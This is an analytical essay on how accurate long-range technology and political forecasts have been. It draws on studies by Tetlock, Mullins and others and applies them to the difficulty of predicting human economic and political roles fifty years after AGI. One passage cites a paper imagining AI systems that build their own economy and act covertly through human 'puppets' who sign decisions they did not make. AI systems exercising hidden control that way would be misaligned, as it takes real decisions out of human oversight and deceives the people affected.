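Here f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Forecasters do best under this rule by giving their honest opinion. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so, and 0.30 if they say 100%.

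A good score may only mean that the questions were easy. Anyone could have predicted in 1990 that Iceland would not build a nuclear weapon. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with simple rules that use no knowledge of the particular case. A no-change rule gives every possible change a probability of zero, while a base-rate rule gives every case the same probability, equal to how often such changes happen. If 12 countries in 100 change, the no-change rule scores 0.12 and the base-rate rule about 0.106. A forecaster who scored 0.11 would do much better than someone who always guessed 50%, which scores 0.25, but would have shown no ability to tell which countries were going to change.

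### How many technology forecasts come true?

Most older forecasts came without probabilities, so researchers can only count how many came true. Albright (2002) did this in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* for the 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener had called "very likely" by the end of the twentieth century in *The Year 2000* (1967). Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and about 45% had a good enough average rating to count as accurate. The futurist Andy Hines later assessed the list himself and judged that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% had come close.

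Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, but fewer than about half were right in every other field, including health, materials, defence, and infrastructure and transport. The panel gave high marks to the forecast that businesses would use computers widely, and very low marks to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright attributes the difference between fields to the fact that computing and communications were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

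Kahn and Wiener seem to have been much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected nearly all of the innovations to arrive, though he admits the wording is ambiguous. If they had given each innovation a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

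#### Trends against opinions

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) is a broader review that looked for what distinguished accurate technology forecasts from the rest. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the project first checked 310 forecasts and a 2012 extension checked 1,055.

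Fye and colleagues examined nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical methods were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Expert forecasts were the most accurate about whether something would happen, while numerical forecasts were the most accurate about when. Forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early.

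One of the researchers, Carie Mullins, then studied only forecasts of ten years or more. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), she and her colleagues checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents. They counted a forecast as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years out in either direction.

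| Subject | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Population | 41% |
| Natural resources | 40% |
| Technology | 37% |
| Energy | 31% |
| Environment | 30% |
| Economy | 18% |

Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, so the economic forecasts did slightly worse than guessing. This is discouraging for anyone predicting wages or employment. But more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which also did fairly badly on other subjects, so the method may partly explain the poor results.

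Forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 34% for ten-year forecasts. The scoring rule may explain the higher rate, because a thirty-year forecast could be off by nine years and still count as a success. So the result doesn't show that distant dates are as easy to predict as near ones.

Mullins's figures don't support her conclusion that every method was better than guessing. Her statistical test looked for methods that were clearly worse than guessing, and a method can pass that test without being any better. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time, though nearly all of them came from RAND's 1964 study, so they aren't much of a guide to experts in general. Forecasts based on numerical trends did much better, succeeding 49% of the time.

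Trends can also mislead. Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002) describes how many major studies overestimated the energy that the United States would use in 2000, because the forecasters had not allowed enough for surprises. One was how much more efficiently people used energy after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

Forecasting the effects of technology seems to be harder still. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts' predictions were only slightly more accurate than those of non-experts.

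### Muehlhauser's seven problems

Success rates vary widely between studies. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports an average accuracy of 76%, about twice the rate Mullins found for technology forecasts. The gap could come from differences in the forecasters, the questions or the scoring.

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, hoping to learn how far to rely on long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), he concludes that past records teach very little, for seven reasons:

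1. Many forecasts are too vague to score.
2. Even when a forecast is precise, the data needed to check it may be missing or unreliable.
3. Forecasters rarely state how confident they are.
4. There is usually no simple rule or rival forecast to compare them with.
5. Forecasters often have little incentive to be accurate, because nobody plans to check.
6. Few studies can show why one group of forecasters did better than another.
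7. The forecasts may differ too much from the ones people want to make now.

One precise forecast that Muehlhauser cites, from 1972, was that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. Anyone can check it against the real figure, about 370, and see that it was slightly too high. He also cites a vague forecast from 1964, that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asks how many robot services count as "many", and whether a machine that was good only at IQ tests would count as "high-IQ".

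The lack of a comparison is probably the most serious of these problems. Success rates depend partly on how surprising the predictions are, so writers can achieve a high one by predicting only what everyone already expects. Mullins did compare her forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser doesn't find her model of guessing convincing because it assumes that an event could fall anywhere within a 59-year period. Even a poorly informed person in 1967 would have known that business computers were more likely than human hibernation.

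### Karnofsky's more favourable reading

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the same grant-maker, took a more hopeful view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He asked the research firm Arb to score predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their science fiction, so nobody could say he had picked people known for being right.

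Asimov was right in 44% of his predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Clarke in 47% and Heinlein in 32%, leaving out ambiguous results. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that people would use the screens of their phones to read books and study documents, but he wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground by 2014. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were much less impressive, such as his prediction that nobody would invent time travel.

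Karnofsky thinks this record is good enough to justify taking predictions about advanced AI seriously. He argues that the three writers were mostly guessing, whereas today's AI forecasters gather evidence, survey experts and practise estimating probabilities. But he accepts that he has no clear benchmark for a good record. Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb filled one in using the average for that writer's dated predictions.

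Arb's figures look worse for predictions about society. Karnofsky gives separate totals for predictions purely about what technology could do, and subtracting those totals from the overall ones leaves the predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture.

| | Right about technology | Right about its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
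| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself, as did the Americans Wise studied. Karnofsky's argument is therefore stronger for forecasts of when AGI will arrive than for forecasts of what people will do afterwards.

#### The case against futurists

The programmer Dan Luu's verdict was much harsher. He took his futurists from a Wikipedia list, so he too avoided choosing people for their results. Several made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Of those he could score, Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that Luu disagrees with Karnofsky about futurists in general and counts their record as evidence against today's long-range predictions.

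Luu thinks these futurists failed because they applied one big idea to everything, knew too little about each subject, and did not study their mistakes. Kurzweil, for example, expected progress to accelerate in almost every field. The people Luu found more accurate knew their subjects in detail, but he chose them from memory, and partly because they had been right.

Scorers disagree widely about how accurate Kurzweil's predictions were. An admirer rated them 86% accurate, while Luu rated the same list 7% accurate. Other assessments that Karnofsky cites fall in between. In those, Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, made ten years ahead, were true about as often as false, but his predictions for 2019, made twenty years ahead, were false almost three times as often as true.

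Luu also describes the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. Caplan usually bets against people who expect something dramatic. This is a good way to win bets, and a forecaster who had always bet that people would keep their jobs would also have an excellent record. But forecasts made this way would give no warning of a major change until it was already very likely.

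### Tetlock's 25-year study

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of Muehlhauser's problems by asking precise questions, collecting probabilities and waiting to see what happened. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports on forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each event would happen within five, ten and 25 years.

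Both groups considered which countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons and confirm it with a test. The 1997 group also considered whether particular borders would change or regions would break away. The researchers defined experts as people who had worked on the subject professionally. Four people in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as experts on nuclear weapons, and nine in 1997 counted as experts on borders.

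The table gives their Brier scores. The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because the researchers calculated the rate from the outcomes, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | Nuclear weapons, all periods | Nuclear weapons, 25 years | Borders, all periods | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change rule | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Base-rate rule | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
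| Non-experts | 0.057 | 0.08 | 0.092 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.097 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts clearly beat both the non-experts and the simple rules. For countries that went on to test a weapon within 25 years, experts had given an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from non-experts. When experts put the chance of a declaration above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

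Experts were no better at forecasting border changes than well-educated people from other fields. Both groups beat the simple rules, but their errors grew about 2.5 times as fast over time as the errors on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than they understand why borders move. An expert could forecast which countries would get nuclear weapons fairly well by asking whether a country had a weapons programme, whether it felt threatened, and whether other countries could persuade or force it to stop.

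Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy on both subjects, and helped most with 25-year forecasts. The researchers think that much of the disagreement between those forecasts was random error, which averaging cancels out.

#### How risk adds up

The forecasters also had to work out how the chance of an event grows over time. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

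1 − (1 − f)^T

A constant risk of 1% a year becomes about 39% over 50 years and 63% over a century. People who gave a five-year probability of 10% or more usually raised it too little for longer periods. The nuclear weapons experts' forecasts came closest to this calculation.

The same mistake could affect forecasts about human influence. Someone might think an irreversible loss of political power is very unlikely in any given year and conclude that it is very unlikely over fifty years. But if the risk were 1% every year, the chance over fifty years would be about 40%. This calculation assumes a constant annual risk, and the risk after AGI might rise or fall a lot.

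#### Weaknesses of the study

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's flaws. The samples were small, and the measure of expertise was crude. Forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They could choose only from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to round it down to zero. Zero made up 65% of the answers.

The good result on nuclear weapons also depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, though Pakistan and North Korea each counted twice over 25 years because both groups had answered questions about them. Experts kept their lead when the researchers assumed that Iran had also built a bomb. This is some evidence that the experts weren't just lucky, but more cases are still needed.

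Tetlock and colleagues chose changes that were uncommon but not extremely rare, so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success. Sceptics can fairly object that these were easy questions from a relatively calm period. Tetlock and colleagues accept that their choice of questions was biased and propose that the two sides agree on harder ones.

They also extended their results beyond 25 years by fitting a curve to the forecasters' errors. On this projection, forecasts about borders would stop beating a constant guess of 50% soon after the fifty-year mark, while experts' forecasts about nuclear weapons would still beat it after a century. But the curve is based on only three forecast horizons, and always guessing 50% is a poor strategy for rare events, so beating it would be a modest achievement.

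#### A question that stays open until 2047

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25, 50 and 100 years. Nobody had done so by 2022, when the 25-year forecasts came due. The other two questions stay open until 2047 and 2097, unless somebody uses a nuclear weapon sooner.

| Chance of nuclear use within | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
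| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Experts scored better at 10 and 25 years because they had thought nuclear war was less likely. If a single nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than non-experts, averaging 0.85 over those two periods against 0.73. The two groups gave almost the same forecast for fifty years ahead, so knowing which was more accurate over the shorter periods doesn't help us choose between them.

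### What carries over to human roles after AGI?

Tetlock's forecasters could start from how often countries had built nuclear weapons or lost territory. Nobody can do this for human roles after AGI, because no society has ever had AGI. A forecaster has to pick some other set of cases, and the choice largely determines the answer. Industrial economies that adopted new machines have never had permanent mass unemployment, which suggests a near-zero probability that humans will lose their roles. But engines replaced most of the working animals whose jobs they could do, which suggests a high probability.

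Labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for a very long time, so a forecaster who always predicted no change would have scored well. But that forecaster would have predicted no change even if machines were about to become able to do every job.

The question also seems more like the one about borders than the one about bombs. Economists can name factors that would matter, such as how much extra customers would pay for a human and who will own the machines. But they have not measured how much extra customers would pay, and ownership depends on laws not yet written. We therefore have little reason to expect that experts on labour or politics would predict the outcome fifty years ahead better than other well-informed people.

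Compute is one of the more promising parts of the question to forecast, because its price and quantity follow trends that people have measured for decades, and forecasters have done best with trends of this kind. Someone predicting wages in 2076 could reasonably trust their estimate of how much compute there will be more than their estimate of how voters will respond to it. Even the compute estimate needs a wide range, because steady trends can end, as the trend in American energy use did with the oil shocks.

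## Why is a fifty-year claim about human roles so hard to test?

Tetlock could score forecasts about nuclear weapons because people could agree 25 years later on which countries had tested one. The claim that "humans will remain relevant" has no outcome as easy to check. To test it, forecasters would first need resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true.

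### Four versions of one claim

Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 and four forecasters each write their own version of the claim for 2080. By 2080, average pay has doubled after inflation and as many people have jobs as before, but labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 1%. Restrepo's model allows this combination. The economy would have grown 120-fold, or about 10% a year.

High wages and a tiny labour share don't determine who is in charge or how people feel about their lives. The example therefore also assumes that in 2080 people make only 10% of major decisions and 80% of adults say their lives have purpose.

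| Measure | Forecast for 2080 | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Average pay, after inflation, is at least as high as in 2030 | Twice as high | True |
| Labour share | Workers receive at least 20% of national income | 1% | False |
| Decisions | People make at least half of the 1,000 largest decisions by governments and companies | 10% | False |
| Reported purpose | At least 70% of adults say their lives have purpose | 80% | True |

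Someone who gave "humans will remain relevant" a 90% chance would get an excellent Brier score of 0.01 if relevance is measured by wages or purpose, but a terrible 0.81 if it is measured by the labour share or decisions. Combining the four measures doesn't help, because the claim fails if it must hold on all four, succeeds if one is enough, and ties on a majority vote.

Even a precise measure such as labour's share of income can leave room for argument, because the result can depend on which economy statisticians count. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a possible future in which AI systems accumulate their own capital and run an economy alongside the human one. Suppose the human economy produces 10 units of income, of which workers receive 6, and the AI economy produces 590. Labour's share is then 60% of the human economy but only 1% of the two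 combined.

The same paper suggests that AI systems might act through human "puppets". A person could then sign every major decision without making any of them. Researchers could look for cases where people rejected an AI's advice and got their way, but this would take far more work than counting signatures.

Forecasters can deal with most of these problems by publishing several precise forecasts and scoring each separately. They still couldn't give a single answer to whether humans had remained relevant, because people mean different things by "relevant".

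### When do the fifty years begin?

A forecast for fifty years after AGI also needs a starting date. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without help. It acknowledges that this definition is somewhat fuzzy and that some prominent people think AGI is already here, citing Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued this in 2023. If they were right, the fifty years end in 2073, but if AGI has to meet the paper's definition of transformative AI, the fifty years have not begun.

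Uncertainty about whether AGI has arrived lets forecasters postpone the deadline for a failed prediction. Suppose a pessimist predicts that nobody will have paid work fifty years after AGI, and in 2073 most people still have jobs. The pessimist can answer that AGI hasn't arrived yet because machines still can't do some kinds of plumbing.

A prediction with no date is even harder to refute. Armstrong and Sotala, who sorted predictions about AI into types, use "scenarios" for claims about what will happen if certain conditions are met. One of their examples is Robin Hanson's 1994 claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. Nobody can show that Hanson was wrong until somebody builds such an AI. They also list a dated prediction, made in 2011, that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade, which had failed by 2021.

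The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tried to avoid this problem. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. Vinge's forecast can therefore be proved wrong, though it has four years left.

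Forecasters could fix the start date by appointing referees. Five referees might agree to announce that AGI had arrived once machines could do every job on a list of 500 occupations. If they had made no announcement by 2060, the forecast would lapse. People would argue about the list and the referees might disagree, but a majority vote would settle the date for scoring.

### One transition and many comparisons

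A fifty-year claim about human roles after AGI is hard to test because nobody has seen another society pass through AGI. The philosopher Karl Popper, in a passage that Farnam Street quotes, argued that scientists cannot test a law if they have only ever seen one unique process. Someone who watches a single caterpillar, however carefully, won't learn that it will become a butterfly. People can predict this change only because they have seen other caterpillars go through it.

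Forecasters look for a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar enough to supply a base rate. Which class they choose can determine the forecast they reach.

| Comparison | What happened | What it suggests for people after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | Machines replaced nearly all of them | They lose paid work |
| Farm workers | Most of their descendants found other jobs | They keep paid work |
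| English aristocrats | They lost power, though many stayed rich | They live well but no longer run things |
| Neanderthals | They disappeared after modern humans spread | They may not survive |

The horse comparison is frightening because horses had survived both canals and railways. According to *learning more from horse employment history*, a horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo in a canal boat as in a cart, so some people expected canals to put many horses out of work. England's demand for horses held up, and the number working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901 despite the railways. In a 1915 booklet, a tractor company still promised that "Some horses will always have to be kept". By 1960 the number of American horses had fallen 85% from its peak.

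Andy Jones points out in *Horses* that engines replaced horses suddenly. Engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years, or 38-fold in total, but most of the horses disappeared within a few decades at the end. He says that 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. That figure looks too high, since the total in 1950 was 70% below its peak, but he is right that steady progress in a machine can lead to sudden replacement.

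Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, reports that horses were one of the most common objections to his argument that AGI would not make human labour worthless. Someone who prefers his view can point to farm workers. Suppose a forecaster thinks the horse comparison implies a 90% chance that people will lose paid work, and the farm-worker comparison a 5% chance. If the forecaster weights the two equally, the overall chance is 47.5%. If horses get a weight of only 20%, it is 22%. Both calculations use the same history, and they differ only in the forecaster's opinion about which group people resemble.

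Some historical comparisons are easier to defend than others, depending on what we mean by humans being relevant. The comparison with farm workers leaves out the most important difference, which is that machines couldn't yet do the jobs those workers moved into. Horses are a poor guide to whether humans will keep political power, because horses never had any. Aristocrats are a better guide, although they lost their power to other people.

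The Neanderthal case is harder to use because researchers still disagree about how much modern humans contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. The two groups also interbred, so many people alive today have some Neanderthal ancestors.

We might have more cases to study if countries adopted AGI decades apart. But they would trade with each other and copy each other's laws, and the first to adopt it might dominate the rest. We would therefore learn much less from ten countries than from ten independent histories.

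### Will GDP and employment still mean anything?

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, may become a poor guide to how well off people are. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth of each product, weighted by its share of spending:

GDP growth = Σ (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, gives an example in which AI automates all production and GDP growth slows down. At first people have only one good and make 2% more of it each year, so GDP grows by 2% a year. AI then speeds up production and allows people to make a second good, which they never tire of. After 14 years of very fast growth, they spend 66/67 of their income on the new good. From then on, they make twice as much of the old good every year but no more of the new one. Annual GDP growth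 is now

(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) ≈ 1.5%

The spending shares don't change, because each time the quantity of the old good doubles, the value of another unit halves. People are far better off than before AI, but GDP is growing more slowly.

Trammell argues that full automation doesn't guarantee fast GDP growth, so slow growth wouldn't prove that little had changed. He still thinks sufficiently advanced AI would probably push growth above 10% a year eventually.

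GDP can also depend on the order of events. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that grows more food every year, then invents string quartets, and later loses them. People end up with exactly as much food as if nobody had invented quartets, but real GDP is lower because the slow growth in quartets held it down and their disappearance reduced it further. He accepts that GDP is a good guide when comparing countries in the same year, or good and bad years in the same decade.

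Wages have a similar weakness. Checking whether average pay has doubled after inflation means comparing prices fifty years apart, and by the end people may mostly be buying products that did not exist at the start. The labour share is safer, because it compares two amounts of money from the same year.

More simply, employment could stop indicating whether human work is needed. If a government paid everyone a salary for spending an hour a week at a workplace, it could report 95% employment even though machines did all the work.

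Even with better statistics, we would still have to decide what matters. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that two societies with similar technology could use it very differently. One might concentrate ownership and take away meaningful work, while the other might shorten working hours and improve health and education. GDP is not designed to measure which society gives people better lives.

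Forecasters can write criteria that are more likely to last by naming things people will probably still need. They could ask whether a worker on median pay can rent a two-bedroom home, feed two children and see a doctor within a week. Someone could check this in 2080 even if nobody used GDP any more.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Popper had a deeper objection to long-range forecasting. He attacked what he called historicism, the view that the social sciences should aim to predict history by finding its laws or patterns. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* quotes the summary from the preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The core of the argument has three steps:

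1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can use scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

Popper thought the argument depended mostly on its second step. "We cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", he wrote. Someone who could write down the discoveries of 2050 in full would already have made them. Popper published a longer proof elsewhere and credited its technique to the computing pioneer Alan Turing.

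Popper's argument applies to human roles because the wage of an electrician in 2080, for example, may depend on how cheaply a robot can rewire an old house, which depends on inventions that nobody has made. But he ruled out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome, and he accepted that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions. One such prediction is "if machines can do all work and compute grows without limit, labour's share will tend to zero".

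New knowledge can overturn a sensible forecast. In *A somewhat delayed annual review*, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg discusses an example from 1940. After physicists had learned to split uranium atoms, *Scientific American* reassured readers that a runaway chain reaction would not blow up New York. In a French experiment with uranium under water, the reaction had died out. But engineers soon learned to change the conditions, by slowing down the particles that split the atoms or by using other materials. Sandberg warns against a similar mistake with AI. Evidence collected under today's conditions may be a poor guide to the future if people can change those conditions.

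#### What survives the argument

In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) discusses Popper's critique. He thinks parts of it ask for too much precision or certainty, and that forecasters can avoid those objections by giving probabilities. He accepts Popper's point about the growth of knowledge, which he considers a major limit on what anyone can say about the future. He adds that history would probably turn out differently if we could run it again. We may still find local patterns, such as how firms respond to a cheaper machine, even if we can't predict where everything will end up.

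I'd expect an objection from climate science here, and Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made it.

He argued that scientists make useful forecasts of the climate in 2100, even though human knowledge will grow a lot by then, and that forecasting advanced AI is a harder task of the same kind. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* replies that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which always hold, while AI forecasts depend on trends that can stop.

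The difference between laws and trends is real. Sandberg explains in the abstract of a talk for the University of Oxford's *Philosophy of Physics Seminar* (2020) that astronomers can look unusually far ahead because they have strong theories and study fairly simple systems with little random disturbance. Economists have neither advantage. But the reply overstates how much climate forecasts depend on laws, because no one can use physics to predict how much coal people will burn. Climate scientists therefore estimate the warming for several levels of emissions. Economists could likewise estimate wages for several amounts of compute and patterns of ownership, without claiming to know which will occur.

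### Does prediction fail beyond human intelligence?

Vinge thought that smarter-than-human machines would create a special barrier to prediction. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, but people can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected smarter machines to bring another speedup of this size. He called their arrival the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the Singularity on the border between what Popper called technological prediction and what he dismissed as prophecy.

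Vinge still made predictions about what lay beyond the barrier. He expected competition to defeat any ban on the technology, considered human extinction possible, and thought there would still be uses for machines with roughly human abilities. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) concluded early in an email discussion of these ideas that Vinge did not literally mean the future would be unknowable. Hanson found Vinge's more careful phrase, "qualitatively less understandable", hard to dispute.

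In an earlier email, Bostrom (1997) noticed a problem with defining the Singularity as the point beyond which prediction becomes meaningless. By that definition, the Singularity would not occur for anyone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction about what comes after it. For example, a beginner at chess can't guess the best program's next move but can be almost certain that it will win.

Another participant told Hanson that forecasters could safely rule out only what physical laws forbid, so a forecast for 2098 made in 1998 would be essentially no better than one made in 1898. Hanson replied that forecasters can become more accurate by giving higher probabilities to more likely outcomes, without ruling anything out for certain.

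Accounting also limits what can happen, however intelligent machines become. Shares of income must add up to 100%, and total pay can't double while labour's share falls from 60% to 1% and the economy grows only tenfold. For pay to double with so small a share, the economy would have to grow 120-fold.

Physics sets looser limits over fifty years. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If this grew by 10% a year, it would reach about 2,300 terawatts after fifty years, or a little over 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. After a hundred years it would exceed all of that sunlight. Physical limits on Earth could therefore end such rapid growth within a century, but they wouldn't rule out the imagined world of 2080. They also wouldn't determine who owned the machines or whether anyone wanted a human nurse.

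### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a forecast of a comet's path, a forecast about jobs can affect the outcome it predicts, by changing laws, investment and what students choose to learn. This effect is called reflexivity.

A warning can prevent the harm it predicts. Trammell suggests that governments could agree in advance on a basic income that grows only if capital's share of income passes 80%. Suppose lawmakers adopt this plan because economists have warned of mass poverty. Wages later collapse, the payments begin, and few people become poor. The economists' forecast looks wrong, although their warning may be why it failed. The plan might also distort the measure, because business owners who disliked the payments could report some profits as salaries to keep capital's recorded share below 80%.

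Other forecasts help to bring about what they predict. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* quotes an interview in which Popper recalled the political "trap" that had caught him as a young man. Communists said that the laws of history made socialism inevitable, so anyone who wanted to reduce the suffering along the way had a duty to help it arrive. A belief that AI will inevitably replace people could work in a similar way, if students stopped training for skilled jobs and investors stopped paying for equipment that helps workers.

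In the RAND example, only one forecast would remain correct after it was announced. When a forecast can be self-fulfilling, there may be two. Suppose the chance that people lose most paid work is 20% if the public thinks it unlikely, and 80% if the public expects it. A trusted forecaster would then be correct whether they announced 20% or 80%. More data about technology wouldn't help them choose, because the announcement itself affects the outcome.

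A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, depending on who listens to it. A warning from a finance ministry might change the tax system, whereas an obscure essay will change nothing. Forecasters can reduce this problem by making a separate forecast for each policy, such as the level of poverty with and without a tax on capital. But a country can follow only one of these policies at a time, so only one forecast can be checked against what happens. Comparing countries that chose different policies would help, though they would differ in other ways too.

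### Forecasters who will not see the result

A forecaster who is 50 in 2030 would be 100 in 2080, and so probably won't live to see whether a fifty-year forecast was right. Vinge died in 2024, six years before the end of the period he had named. People who don't expect to see the result have less reason to work hard on a forecast or to admit doubts. Muehlhauser lists weak incentives among the obstacles to learning from old forecasts.

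Prize money gives forecasters little incentive to be accurate over such a long period. At an interest rate of 5%, a prize of $1,000 in fifty years is worth about $87 today, while a dramatic prediction can sell books and attract invitations this year. Heirs could collect the prize, and a university or bank could stake its reputation on a forecast, but the institution would have to survive and still care about the result.

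Forecasters could also earn their scores sooner by breaking a distant prediction into steps. *When Decay Meets Stakes* proposes scoring public forecasts about the next few years, then linking them into chains that lead towards the distant outcome. A reader objected that uncertainty builds up quickly. If each of five steps has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance that all five happen is

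0.8^5 ≈ 33%

The essay replies that the steps often share causes, so multiplying their probabilities can make the chain look weaker than it is. This is correct. If the five steps always happened together, the chance of all five would be 80%. But the forecaster then has to estimate how closely the steps are related, and can test only the steps that are due soon enough to observe.

### Costly to check or impossible to know?

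A foundation with enough money and patience could overcome some of these difficulties. It could pay referees to decide when AGI had arrived, keep the exact wording of each forecast, and fund surveys for fifty years. This is possible, though it would be expensive and someone might abandon it halfway.

No budget could buy a full description of a discovery before anyone had made it, or a look at the history in which people ignored a warning. Nor could a single outcome show whether a probability was right. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that most people will still earn a living fifty years after AGI, another gives 60%, and most people do. The result favours the more confident forecaster by only

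0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33 to 1

It would take eleven independent transitions to AGI, all with the same result, to favour that forecaster by more than 20 to 1.

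## What do experts and forecasters expect now?

Experts have forecast how AI will affect work up to 2050 and when machines will overtake people, but few have tried to predict what people will be doing fifty years after that. Most recent forecasts are about paid work, and hardly any are about who will hold power.

### The American economy in 2050

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected the most detailed forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the questions.

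They forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as they are. This falls just short of AGI because people are still better at some tasks. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2050. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was about 62% in early 2026.

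| | Yearly growth, overall | Yearly growth, rapid AI | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

All four groups therefore expected most adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, even if AI had overtaken people at most tasks twenty years earlier. Economists put unemployment at 6% in that case, and AI specialists at 8%. An ageing population accounts for part of the fall in participation. Karger and colleagues compared economists' forecasts for rapid and slow progress, and attributed about 10 million lost workers to AI.

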